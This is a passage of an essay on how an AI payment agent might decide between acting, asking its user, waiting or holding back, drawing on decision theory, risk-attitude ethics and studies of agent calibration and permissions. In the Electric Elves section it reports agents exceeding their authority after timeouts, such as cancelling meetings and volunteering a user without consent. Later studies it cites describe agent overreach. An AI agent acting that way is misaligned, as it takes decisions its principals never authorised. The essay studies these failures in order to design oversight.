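All these results depend on *p*. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that 1 − *c*/*L* is the threshold with the lowest expected cost if the agent's confidence is well calibrated, meaning that it is right in 95% of the cases where it is 95% sure. They also prove that consistent overconfidence or underconfidence raises the cost. Suppose the agent is 97% sure of Ben's bill, just above his caution level, but agents this confident are right only 92% of the time. It pays without asking, at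 an expected loss of $6.96, when asking would have cost $3.

In tests, eight language models predicted outcomes such as hotel cancellations and loan approvals, then chose whether to act on each prediction or pass it to a person. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and situation.

The models also differed widely in their built-in caution. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be and looked for the accuracy at which each model handed off half of its decisions. For GPT-5-mini it was 53%. Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B were so cautious that the estimate came out above 100%. Size and model family didn't predict the differences. An operator who switches models could therefore change how often Ben gets asked, even if his settings stay the same.

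Just telling a model the stakes doesn't reliably fix this. When told that a wrong action was four times as bad as asking, Qwen3.5-9B made the better choice in 63.9% of cases, up from 62.0%. The figure rose to 78.8% when the model could also reason at length. With both changes, GPT-5-mini went from 64.7% to 87.1%. Stronger models may do better, but the calculation is simple enough for ordinary software. The operator could estimate *p* from the agent's record on similar invoices and have a program apply each person's threshold.

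The burden of asking is also uncertain, and it depends on the question. Ana can answer "Did Harlow Heating service your boiler last week?" in a few seconds, but "Please check this invoice" could take her ten minutes. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) measures the burden on a user by counting an agent's questions and adding penalties that reflect how demanding and how justified each one is. It multiplies this burden by a weight for how much performance the user would give up to avoid it, then subtracts the result from the agent's performance score. The weight could differ between people, so the same question could lower the score by different amounts for Ana and Ben.

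### When the person misses the mistake

So far we have assumed that Ben always gives the right answer. But he may approve a false invoice because he is busy, or because it looks as plausible to him as it did to the agent. If he catches only a share *q* of the errors, asking is better than acting when *q*(1 − *p*)*L* exceeds *c*.

Suppose Ben catches 30% of errors. Asking him then saves about $1.31 on average but costs $3, so the agent does better to pay without asking. Asking would be worthwhile only if he caught at least 69% of errors. He might also reject some genuine bills by mistake, which would make asking even less attractive.

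This result is uncomfortable because it gives the agent more freedom precisely where the human check is weak. But the agent can also hold back. Suppose a bigger payment has a weighted loss of $900 if it is wrong and a gain of $25 if it is right, and the agent is again 95% sure. If Ben caught every error, asking him would be best, with an expected value of $20.75. If he catches only 30% of errors, asking has an expected value of −$10.75 and paying without asking −$21.25. Both values are negative, so the agent should do neither until it has found a better check, such as calling the supplier on the number printed on last year's bill.

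A better question could also raise *q*. If the account number has changed since the last bill, the prompt "Pay $200 to Harlow Heating?" omits the most useful clue, so the agent should show Ben the old and new numbers side by side. It should also ask only about doubtful payments, since each needless question can make him less attentive to the next.

### Waiting, smaller steps and undo

Besides acting, asking or holding back, the agent can usually delay the decision. If Ben's bill isn't due until Friday, the agent can wait for more evidence, or for a time when a question would bother him less. Horvitz recommended considering the user's attention and deferring a service until it would be less distracting. In Tang and colleagues' framework, the value of staying silent includes the chance to step in later.

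Waiting can make it sensible to ask more questions. Suppose the agent collects its questions into one message each evening, which lowers the cost of each from $3 to $1. Ana's expected loss of $1.45 is now higher than the cost of asking, so the agent should also ask about her boiler invoice. Her caution level has risen from 0.897 to 0.966, although her finances have not changed. The agent must also add the cost of delay, and a bill due tonight may not be able to wait for the evening message.

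The agent can also do part of the job. When LookOut couldn't work out the exact time of a meeting, it showed the user the relevant week instead of guessing. The payment agent could fill in the transfer and leave Ben to send it. Smaller steps reduce risk if the agent learns something between them, but it gains nothing by splitting a $200 payment into four payments of $50 to the same unverified account. Splitting can also hide the real stakes, because a hundred payments of $200 to a false supplier might each pass Ana's test and together cost her $20,000. The agent should treat them as one decision about whether to trust the supplier.

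In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied where to place checks in a longer task. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. When the final result looked wrong, people typically went back through the history to find the first error, corrected it and had the agent redo everything after it. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. The researchers then built a model that chooses checkpoints to minimise the expected time spent checking, finding and correcting errors, and redoing steps. The model bases this choice on how reliable each step is and how long it would take to check and redo.

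In the main experiment, 48 participants supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. With the model's checkpoints, tasks took 13.54% less time on average than with a single check at the end (229 seconds instead of 265), and 81% of participants preferred the checkpoints. Most of the benefit came from catching errors early. Checkpoints shortened tasks by about 29% when the agent went wrong near the start and by about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but made them 4.5% longer when the error came late.

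This supports checking before mistakes can spread. If the agent misreads the supplier's name, for instance, every later step will be wrong. But the study compared the checkpoints only with a single check at the end, and it used the same settings for everyone on a given task. It also measured only time. Redoing a shopping task takes a few minutes, while a check after Ben's money has left his account may come too late to help him. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future work consider compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. For a payment, the check would naturally come just before the agent sends the money.

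The remaining alternative is to make the action easier to undo. For a kind of payment that Ben has already agreed to, the agent could schedule the transfer for tomorrow and notify him that he can cancel it. Suppose the notice costs him $0.50 of attention and cancelling costs $1. If he misses the error, he still has his original chance of a refund. With the threefold weight on his losses, the expected costs are:

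| Choice | Ben catches every error | Ben catches 30% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Pay now | $4.35 | $4.35 |
| Ask, then pay if he approves | $3.00 | $6.05 |
| Notify him and pay tomorrow | $0.65 | $3.59 |

The delayed payment is the best option in both columns, provided that one more day does no harm. This result may overstate its advantage, because Ben could easily give a notice less attention than a question he has to answer. The agent also can't tell whether he read the notice and agreed or never saw it. A cancellation window therefore suits payments he has already consented to. It can't replace the treasurer's missing signature, and it shouldn't be how Ben first learns of a new kind of payment.

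### When nobody answers

A person may also fail to reply. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, encountered this problem with Electric Elves, a system that helped their research group at the University of Southern California run its daily business. Each member had an agent, called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for presentations and order lunch.

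The first version of Friday learned from examples when to decide for itself and when to ask. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely, while colleagues sat in a meeting room not knowing whether the user would come. The researchers then had Friday make the decision if the user didn't answer within five minutes. It then made some serious mistakes. One agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Tambe's agent cancelled a meeting with the division director, and once volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give. Another agent postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

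Some of these mistakes came from generalising too far from a few examples, but Scerri and colleagues also blamed the rigid way the agent transferred control. It either handed over a decision and waited, or took it back at a fixed time whether or not it was ready to decide. If the user didn't respond within five minutes, for example, Friday had to decide whether to cancel the meeting with no more information than when it had asked.

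They replaced this with "transfer-of-control strategies", planned sequences of handovers and delays. In their notation, H(5)A means that the human has five minutes to decide, after which the agent decides. D is a change that allows more time, such as moving the meeting back by 15 minutes. Under the strategy eDeA, the agent asks a person, makes such a change, asks again and only then decides itself.

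To choose a strategy, the agent estimates how good each party's decision would be, how soon the person is likely to reply, how quickly the harm from waiting grows and how much harm a delay would cause. It should take the decision back once the expected harm from waiting longer outweighs the benefit of having the person decide. Users at their desks took about five minutes to reply on average, and users with a handheld device took about an hour, so the best plan changed as people moved around.

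In the researchers' calculations for a small meeting with the user in the office, deciding at once scored 14.8, and asking first and deciding later if necessary scored 41.9. Asking and then waiting indefinitely scored −277. For a large meeting at which an absent user had only a passive role, asking first scored 14.6, no better than deciding at once.

Higher stakes didn't always lead the agent to ask more questions. As the researchers raised the penalty for rescheduling in their model, the agent asked more often at first, then less often. Once the penalty was high enough, leaving the meeting alone was clearly the better choice, and the agent didn't need a person to confirm it.

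About ten people used Electric Elves between June and December 2000, and the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. Agents made many of the meeting delays on their own, and after the change they never repeated the serious early mistakes. Users could also set firm limits, such as forbidding an agent to move meetings to lunchtime. The evidence comes from a small group that included the system's designers, and the main comparison is with the system's failed first version. But the agents ran around the clock in a working office, which is a harder test than most laboratory studies.

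The most important part of a payment strategy is what the agent does if it gets no answer. If Ana doesn't answer a question about a routine bill, the agent can reasonably pay it just before the deadline, provided that her consent covers it and a late fee would cost more than the likely loss. With Ben, it might ask, request a few more days from the supplier, ask again and then hold back. For the charity, the agent can remind Carol and the treasurer and request more time, but it can never decide to pay when time runs out, because that would treat the treasurer's silence as approval.

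Each Friday agent in Electric Elves served one person. It considered the nuisance to colleagues, but it never had to follow instructions from two people at once. The payment agent can treat separate accounts the same way, running a different sequence for each principal. A joint account is harder, because Electric Elves doesn't settle what the agent should do if Ana approves the flat's gas bill within a minute and Ben doesn't answer all day.

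## Choosing whose attitude to risk the agent should follow

The agent paid Ana's boiler invoice but asked about Ben's, because it counted each dollar he lost as three to reflect his stakes. An operator could also justify extra care by assuming that Ben is cautious about risk. These two reasons can lead to different decisions about the same invoice.

### Stakes and attitude in the arithmetic

The agent's choice between acting, asking and holding back relied on expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. Utility measures how good an outcome is for the person, so it needn't rise in proportion to money. Ben's first $850 each month pays for his housing, while the next $850 would only make his life more comfortable, so it would benefit him less. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, and it gives him good reason to refuse some gambles that would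 make money on average. It is part of his stakes because it concerns what the money does for him.

On this reading of utility, the theory leaves no room for further caution. A gamble that pays 100 or 0 units of utility at even odds has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, so a rational person must prefer it to a guaranteed 49.

Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, defends a more permissive theory called risk-weighted expected utility. It starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by *r*(*p*) instead of *p*, where *p* is the chance of doing at least that well and *r* is the person's risk function. For someone who squares probabilities, *r*(*p*) = *p*², and the gamble is worth 0 + 0.25 × 100 = 25, so this person would rather have a certain 30. Someone with *r*(*p*) = √*p*, who gives good outcomes extra weight,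 would value the same gamble at about 71.

Buchak's own example is a choice between a dull job with a utility of 4 and a risky start-up. The start-up guarantees a utility of 1, with an 80% chance of at least 3 more, a 30% chance of a further 2 and a 1% chance of another 1. Its expected utility is 4.01, just enough to justify leaving the job. For the person who squares probabilities, the start-up is worth only 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.1001, so they should stay in the job.

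People's choices give some support to a separate risk function. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes a pair of choices from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Expected utility theory can't accommodate both preferences, because the riskier option in each choice gives up an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million. Squaring the probabilities fits both preferences if $5 million is worth between about 1.2 and 3 times as much to the person as $1 million.

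For payments, the new theory changes one term. Acting is now worth −*L* + *r*(*p*)(*G* + *L*), and asking is worth −*c* + *r*(*p*)*G*. The gain *G* cancels, so the agent should act without asking when *r*(*p*) exceeds 1 − *c*/*L*. Here is Ben's boiler invoice again, with the agent 95% sure and a question costing $3:

| What is true of Ben | Loss counted | *r*(*p*) | Caution level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
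| No special reason for care | $29 | *p* | 0.897 | Act |
| A lost dollar hurts three times as much | $87 | *p* | 0.966 | Ask |
| He gives bad outcomes extra weight | $29 | *p*² | 0.947 | Act, narrowly |
| Both of these | $87 | *p*² | 0.983 | Ask |
| A lost dollar hurts three times as much, but he likes a gamble | $87 | √*p* | 0.932 | Act |

(The table treats the loss from a mistake as one fixed sum. Separating the mistakes that end in a refund from the rest shifts some caution levels slightly but changes none of the results.)

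If Ben builds up three months' savings, the threefold weight should shrink, but his attitude to risk may not change. The last row is awkward because a daring Ben would want the agent to pay even though he can't easily afford a mistake, and it isn't obvious that the agent should do as he wants.

### Three views of deciding for someone else

The philosopher Johanna Thoma takes up this problem in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022). Suppose a patient can either lose two years of life for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 18. The gamble costs less on average, 1.8 years, but a cautious patient could reasonably refuse it. Thoma asks what someone choosing for that patient should do if they agree with the patient about how good each outcome is and how likely. She distinguishes three views:

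- **Permissive:** the decision-maker may use any rationally permissible risk attitude, including their own.
- **Required:** the decision-maker must use one particular attitude, whatever they or the patient happen to feel about risk.
- **Deferential:** the decision-maker should use the patient's attitude, or their best guess at it after taking reasonable steps to find out.

Suppose Ana hates errors of any size and squares probabilities, and the agent is 94% sure of her boiler invoice. Her caution level is 0.947, which is above 0.94, so a deferential agent asks before paying. The permissive view allows the operator to run the agent on a risk-neutral setting of 0.897, in which case it pays. The required view doesn't settle the case until someone specifies which attitude is required.

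Thoma argues that a great deal depends on questions like whether Ana loses anything if the agent pays and the invoice turns out to be genuine. Buchak treats a risk attitude as instrumental, a way of pursuing the things one values. If that is right, Ana gets everything she wanted, and the case for deferring to her is shaky. Other decision theorists, including Stefánsson and Bradley, hold that people value chances for their own sake. In that case, the operator has still exposed Ana to a risk she minded, even though the invoice was genuine.

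Respect for autonomy might still favour deferring to an instrumental attitude to risk, but not to every habit of choice. Thoma imagines a shopper who always takes the left of two identical lettuces. Handing the shopper the one on the right would not wrong them. A risk attitude may be closer to a person's character than this habit is, but a cautious person might still be happy with a bolder representative. Ana, for example, may hate mistakes but hate being asked about them even more.

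Ben, who likes to gamble, is a harder case for the permissive view. The view's best-known defence comes from Luc Bovens, who holds that a decision-maker may be more cautious than the patient because they would feel responsible if things went badly. Thoma replies that if the choice of attitude is the decision-maker's prerogative, it's unclear why they may choose only more caution, and not less. This is especially worrying when the decision-maker is a company, because an operator that wants its product to feel effortless has a commercial reason to ask its customers less often than they would like, and the permissive view would allow that.

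In Carol's case, deference means following the charity's attitude to risk, even if Carol herself likes to gamble, because the money belongs to the charity. The agent should look for something the charity has decided, such as a reserves policy.

Thoma cites a meta-analysis by Polman and Wu, which found that people's predictions of what others would choose have little to do with what they choose on others' behalf. People are sometimes more cautious for others than for themselves and sometimes bolder, so studies of behaviour don't settle whose attitude to risk the agent should follow. More usefully, Thoma observes that the case for deference is probably stronger when the decision-maker stands in for someone who would otherwise have made the choice. This fits Ana's and Ben's household bills well. *Should doctors take more risks when treating risk seeking patients*, from Philosophy and Medicine,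 reports a similar argument by Makins that doctors who defer to patients' preferences about outcomes should also defer to their attitudes to risk.

### A representative or a tool

Clatterbuck and colleagues apply Thoma's views to AI agents and expect designs to cluster around two models. A "proxy agent" represents its user, as a lawyer or personal assistant does, and should take risks roughly as the user would. An "off-the-shelf tool" is meant to produce good results. Its developer fixes or tightly limits its attitude to risk, and users keep control by choosing among tools whose records they can compare.

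They compare the tool model to a menu of investment portfolios. In one broker's illustration, covering 1970 to 2014, the conservative portfolio returned 8.1% a year with a worst loss of 14%, and the aggressive one returned 10.0% with a worst loss of 44.4%. Customers pick one, and none of the options is all shares or all bonds. Intermediate designs include an agent that adapts to its user within limits and one with a default that the user can partly adjust.

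Which model fits the payment agent depends on the task. When it asks Ben's landlord for an extra week, it speaks for Ben, and it would misrepresent him if it bluffed more boldly than he would. When it pays the electricity bill, he probably cares only that the right amount arrives on time. The operator could therefore have the agent follow Ben's attitude to risk closely in negotiations and offer two or three well-tested settings for routine bills.

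Under both models, the developer still has duties. Clatterbuck and colleagues start from the duty of care that manufacturers owe their customers. A developer is negligent if it never finds out how an agent behaves at different risk settings, and reckless if it knows that a setting is dangerous and releases it without adequate precautions. They want developers to test each setting and publish the results. For a travel assistant, these would include the share of flights missed and the average time spent in airports. A payment company might report false invoices paid, late fees and questions asked per month.

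Clatterbuck and colleagues also see reasons to limit the attitudes to risk on offer. An extremely risk-seeking investment agent might put all of a client's money into lottery tickets, and they doubt that a responsible developer could sell such an agent. They don't say exactly where the limit should be, because it depends on the stakes and the kind of task.

A developer also can't meet these duties by getting a user to click "approve" at the last second. In 2018 an Uber test car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before it hit and killed a pedestrian, and prosecutors charged only the driver who was supervising it. A payment prompt that reaches Ben a minute before the bank's deadline would similarly shift blame to him.

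### When nobody knows the person's attitude

On the day Ben signs up, the operator knows nothing about his attitude to risk. Buchak argues that you can't subject someone to a risk you aren't sure he would take. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and the injury is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and slightly ease a pulled muscle. Buchak thinks you should give him ice, even if you might choose heat for yourself.

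Buchak's "Risk Principle" generalises the example. Under this principle, if you know someone's risk attitude, you should choose as they would. If you don't, you should use the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. Someone who never leaves home for fear of a road accident is not being reasonable, even if their preferences are perfectly consistent, because they give too little weight to everything else.

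The argument for the principle is that when another choice would have turned out better, the decision-maker owes the person affected a reason, and the reason must be stronger the worse off that person ends up. "It might have been a spasm" is a weak reason to give someone in intense pain. If he was known to think the risk worth taking, that would be a good reason, so the decision-maker should follow his own attitude to risk when it is known. The principle still gives some weight to the better outcomes, rather than considering only the worst case.

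Buchak extends this to groups. Picture choosing a policy with an equal chance of turning out to be any of the people it affects. Buchak holds that everyone in that position should choose with the cautious default attitude. The policy they agree on then gives extra weight to those who end up worse off, without ignoring the rest. An operator choosing a starting setting for all new customers would, on this reasoning, give more weight to people in Ben's position than to people in Ana's. (Two people with known, conflicting attitudes to a joint payment need a different treatment, which comes later.)

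Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the principle counts exposure to losses as a harm but neglects missed gains. A client whose financial planner is too cautious loses the chance of a better retirement and has grounds to complain. Insisting that losses matter much more is already risk-averse, so the argument assumes part of what it should prove. Thoma also finds the asymmetry under-explained. In later work, Buchak defends it as fairness among a person's possible future selves, with special concern for the worst off. But it is hard to see why that concern should lapse once the person says he likes risk.

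Others disagree about taking risks for people who are already badly off. Hecht, whom Thoma discusses, argues that taking a risk for someone can be permissible when it gives them a chance at a minimally decent life. Jonker thinks that vulnerability gives especially strong reasons for caution. Either view could fit Ben. Caution would protect him from a false boiler invoice, but if a doubtful $60 deposit is his one chance at a much cheaper flat, holding back might harm him more than losing the $60 would.

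The extension to groups has drawn separate criticism. Nebel's *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) argues that when a policy's results are uncertain, Buchak's approach can recommend options that every rational person affected would reject, and even options certain to produce a worse distribution. Weithman's *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* (2025) rejects the assumption that people should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. Both objections concern the step from one person to a whole society, so they weaken the advice about the stranger's shoulder less.

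A cautious default therefore seems defensible for a new customer, mainly because it is temporary. The agent can ask Ben how he feels about risk and, within limits, adopt his answer. The operator still has to check which option is more cautious. Holding back a doubtful payment to a new supplier is usually cautious, but holding back the rent may not be.

### One customer or ten thousand

An operator that sets its agent's caution level sets it for many people at once. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), Thoma shows that this can change which setting looks right.

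Suppose an automated rescue centre can either save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Many people would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma thinks this choice is neither irrational nor immoral. Now suppose a designer must set the policy for 100 such cases, all independent. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people. Always gambling saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Always choosing the certain rescue therefore looks very hard to defend as a policy, even though the same caution looked sensible in a single case.

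In a second example, a self-driving car can either stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Over 100,000 such situations, staying in lane would kill 300 people on average and changing lanes would kill 200. There is only about a 0.7% chance that changing lanes would kill more than 250.

Thoma's "moral proxy problem" is whether an agent acts for its individual user or for someone who controls many agents, such as a designer or regulator. An agent acting for the user may need to be risk-averse, while one acting for the designer should be risk-neutral in each decision, because the combined outcome of all the agents' decisions will almost certainly be better.

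The same conflict arises with payments. Suppose 10,000 customers share Ana's finances and her dislike of errors, and each receives a $200 boiler invoice that the agent is 94% sure is genuine. Each customer, considered alone, would want the agent to ask before paying. Asking them all costs $30,000 in time and attention. If the agent pays without asking, it makes about 600 mistakes, of which 60 are never refunded, at a total cost of about $17,400. As long as the mistakes are independent, paying without asking will almost certainly cost less than asking.

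The operator's total doesn't help the 60 people who lose $200 each. Thoma stresses that cases like these aren't coordination problems. Ana's odds stay the same whatever setting other customers have, so a better total gives her no reason of her own to accept a bolder agent. The independence assumption can also fail. One fraudster with a convincing template could fool the agent 10,000 times in a week, and averaging would then give even the operator little protection.

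When money can make up for a loss, insurance could remove much of the conflict. A charge of $1.74 per invoice would cover the average loss, and if the operator refunded every mistake in full, even a very cautious Ana should prefer paying $1.74 to answering a $3 question. This would help Ben less if the refund arrived after his rent was due. His losses should also still count three times as much after the change of perspective, because Thoma argues for risk neutrality about value, and a lost dollar takes more value from him.

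How often one person faces similar risks also matters. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that many people would refuse a single coin toss that pays $1,000 on heads and costs $750 on tails, but would be more willing to accept 100 of them. The chance of losing money overall falls from 50% to about 7%. Ana pays so many small bills that good and bad results should average out, which favours a relaxed setting for each one. Ben may not get that many chances, because one bad month could cost him his flat. A charity replaces its roof perhaps once in a generation, so it has few chances to offset a bad result.

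Thoma doesn't claim to resolve the problem. Following individual users can produce totals that are almost certainly worse, while following the designer gives companies or governments control over choices that people used to make for themselves. For payments from a person's own account, the individual's perspective seems better because they bear the loss. The operator's perspective suits fraud controls, which work better for everyone when nobody can switch them off.

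### What financial advisers have to do

Regulators already expect financial firms to fit risk to the person. In the United States, the federal rule *Regulation best interest* (eCFR, current to August 2026) covers brokers who recommend investments to ordinary customers. A broker must have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation could suit at least some customers and is in the best interest of this particular one, given a profile that includes their financial situation, need for ready cash and risk tolerance. A series of recommendations must also be acceptable when taken together, even if each would pass alone. The *Staff Bulletin* from the SEC, the US securities regulator, lists risk tolerance in the same way for investment advisers.

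The UK rule separates stakes from attitude more sharply. The Financial Conduct Authority's *COBS 9A.2 Assessing suitability* requires a firm that gives investment advice or manages a portfolio to find out both the client's ability to bear losses and their risk tolerance. A recommendation must then fit both.

Unlike the formula, the UK test doesn't let enthusiasm for risk make up for an inability to bear the loss. In the last row of Ben's table, the agent paid without asking because his taste for gambles outweighed his tight budget. An operator could copy the UK test by giving Ben two limits, one based on what he can afford and one on what he is comfortable with, and having the agent obey the stricter.

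These rules cover investments, not household bills, so they are only a model. A US broker's customer can also turn down a recommendation, whereas the payment agent may act before Ben has seen anything, which if anything calls for more care. The UK's *Assessment of suitability and appropriateness*, as it stood in early 2025, left the firm responsible for suitability even when an automated system made the decision to trade.

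### Is it paternalism?

Ben might object that it's his money, and that if he is willing to risk it, a payment company shouldn't be more careful than he is. Clatterbuck and colleagues use a common definition of paternalism as interfering with someone's autonomy, without their consent, because you believe it will benefit them.

Much of what the agent does for Ben is not paternalistic. When it weighs his losses by how much they would actually harm him, it is judging by his own interests. A cautious default that he can change in a minute leaves the decision with him. Some limits protect other people, such as the treasurer's signature or a cap on payments that the operator would have to refund. Thoma adds that imposing a choice is paternalistic only if the choice was legitimately the person's to make, and nobody has a claim to decide alone how a charity spends its money.

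The charge does hold if the operator thinks poor people shouldn't take chances and so overrides a setting that Ben knowingly chose for his own account. It would also hold if the company quietly gave Ana a bolder agent than she asked for because it thinks she worries too much.

The stricter-of-two-limits rule comes close to this line because it can hold Ben to a caution he doesn't share. A comparison with human advisers suggests how to keep the rule acceptable. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that an adviser can't stop a client from putting all his savings into cryptocurrency but doesn't have to help him do it. Likewise, the payment agent can decline to send Ben's rent money to a doubtful account on its own initiative, provided that he can still send it himself. Ben then has to make a few taps on his phone, but he keeps the final say. For smaller sums, where a mistake would annoy him without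 putting his home at risk, the operator should have the agent follow Ben's own attitude to risk, once the operator has a trustworthy way to find out what it is.

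## Estimating each person's caution level

To follow Ben's attitude to risk, the operator first has to find out what it is. His caution level also depends on how much a mistake would hurt him and how much a question would bother him, and Ben probably couldn't put a figure on any of these. The operator has five kinds of evidence to work from:

| Evidence | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
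|---|---|---|
| Settings and stated wishes | What the person wants, as they understand it | People also change settings just to stop the prompts |
| Past approvals and refusals | What they accept in practice | A "yes" may be a habit, or mean only that this bill was genuine |
| Choices between gambles | Attitude to risk | Answers depend on the wording and on whether the money is real |
| Similar users | A first guess about someone new | The person may be unlike them |
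| Context, such as an account's purpose | The stakes, and whose money it is | It reveals little about temperament |

None of this can replace consent, so the estimate only affects how often the agent checks with Ben about payments he has already agreed to let it make.

### Choices between gambles

Economists often measure attitudes to risk with a list of paired bets. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, gave people ten choices between a safe option A, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky option B, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. In the first row, both options had a 10% chance of the higher prize, and the chance rose by 10 points with each row. Here are some of the rows:

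| Row | Chance of the higher prize | Average payout, A | Average payout, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 |
| 6 | 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 |
| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 |
| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 |

Someone who cares only about the average payoff chooses A in the first four rows and switches to B in row 5. A cautious person switches later and a bold one earlier. Suppose Ben switches in row 7. By choosing A in row 6, he gives up 51 cents on average to avoid the chance of getting only 10 cents.

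Holt and Laury convert the switching point into a number, *k*, by assuming that *x* dollars have a utility of *x*<sup>1−*k*</sup>/(1 − *k*). A risk-neutral person has a *k* of about zero, and a higher *k* means more caution. Ben's switch in row 7 puts his *k* between 0.41 and 0.68.

That calculation assumes all of Ben's caution comes from the diminishing value of money. Suppose instead that he values every dollar equally and squares probabilities, like the cautious person in Buchak's theory. Option A is then worth 1.60 + 0.40*p*² to him and option B 0.10 + 3.75*p*², so he prefers B once *p* passes 0.67 and again switches in row 7. The list alone therefore can't separate his stakes from his attitude to risk, and an operator that has already counted Ben's losses triple because of his tight budget could count the same caution twice.

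The results also depended heavily on what was at stake. Holt and Laury tested 212 people, mostly students, at three American universities. They paid out on one randomly chosen row, then repeated the list with prizes 20 times as large, sometimes real and sometimes imaginary:

| Prizes | Risk-averse | Risk-neutral | Risk-loving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, paid in cash | 66% | 26% | 8% |
| 20 times larger, imaginary | 56% | 29% | 15% |
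| 20 times larger, paid in cash | 81% | 13% | 6% |

Most people were risk-averse in every version, but the share ranged from 56% to 81%, mainly because some versions used imaginary money and others used real money. With cash prizes 90 times the original size, people chose the safe option 7.2 times on average, up from 5.2. With imaginary prizes of that size, the average was 5.3.

Critics pointed out that participants had always faced the large cash prizes after the other versions, so practice might explain some of the change. Holt and Laury responded in 2005 with a new experiment in which most participants saw only one version. Raising real prizes twentyfold increased the average number of safe choices from 5.7 to 6.7, while raising imaginary ones barely changed it (5.6 to 5.7). A sign-up quiz with pretend money would therefore probably make Ben look bolder than he is with his own money.

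Even the length of the list can affect the estimate. In *Measuring risk aversion with lists*, Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre found that removing some rows made people appear less risk-averse.

In the third paper of their report, Clatterbuck and colleagues review this research and advise developers not to rely on hypothetical gambles. People seem more cautious when they buy a lottery ticket than when they sell one. More worryingly, different methods produce different rankings of who is more cautious, so Ben might come out bolder than Ana on one test and more cautious than her on another.

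### Asking people what they want

Asking people directly how willing they are to take risks may work better. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a survey by Dohmen and others in which about 22,000 Germans rated their willingness from 0 to 10. The answers measured people's general tendencies fairly reliably and predicted how they behaved in experiments with real money. But answers about particular areas of life, such as driving, health and finance, correlated at only about 0.5, so someone who risks missing a flight may be very careful with a pension.

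The settings people choose are harder to interpret. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 16 participants answered questions about their habits with AI agents before the test of a new permission system. Thirteen used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts, and only three read the prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes users who switch on blanket approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

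In the earlier formula, such a setting is evidence of a high cost of asking, *c*. That is a good reason to ask Ben fewer or easier questions, but a wrong payment might still bother him. The operator should try to lower *c*, for example by collecting questions into one evening message, before concluding that he is relaxed about risk.

Settings can reveal more about a person's caution when they offer more specific options. The system in *Options, Not Clicks* let people say "always" within a boundary, such as emails to one company's addresses. They chose this 3.5 times as often as they chose a blanket "always" in the ordinary version. Ben might tell the agent always to pay his water company up to $60, which reveals far more about his caution than a switch labelled "fewer prompts".

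People can still write rules that protect them poorly. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared users' own standing rules with case-by-case approval and automated review. According to a summary in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, and the users' rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. People explicitly approved most of the overreach as it happened.

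### Predicting from similar people and a few examples

An operator with thousands of customers could try to guess Ben's wishes from those of people like him. Two studies from November 2025 tested such predictions for access to personal data. They are the closest evidence available for payments.

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. For each item of data that a task might use, such as a passport number or a list of favourite films, participants could share it always, share it this once, withhold it this once or never share it.

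The researchers then predicted these choices in two ways. Collaborative filtering, which shopping sites use to recommend products, looks for people with similar past decisions. In-context learning puts examples of a person's own decisions into a language model's prompt, here along with details such as age and attitude to privacy. The final system combined them by adding the filter's most confident predictions to the prompt. The researchers tested it on 7,563 decisions from 181 people:

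| Information about the person's past decisions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.9% |
| Decisions from 1–4 tasks | 77.7% |
| Decisions from 4–16 tasks | 85.1% |
| The same, counting only the most confident 25.9% of predictions | 94.4% |

A few examples helped a lot. Without any history, the system did worse than a program that always answered "share" would have done, because about 69% of the decisions were to share. Knowing Ben's age and education can't replace knowing a few of his past decisions.

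The test also left out "this once" answers and counted only "always" and "never". For the banking tool, 62% of answers were "this once", meaning the person wanted the assistant to ask again next time. A payment agent needs to predict whether Ben wants to be asked, so the 85.1% doesn't show how well it would do.

Accuracy also varied between people, averaging 97.6% for the most predictable fifth and 69.7% for the least predictable fifth. For one person who shared freely for travel and health but refused for shopping and finance, the system was right only 49% of the time. When the filter made a wrong recommendation, the language model tended to follow it.

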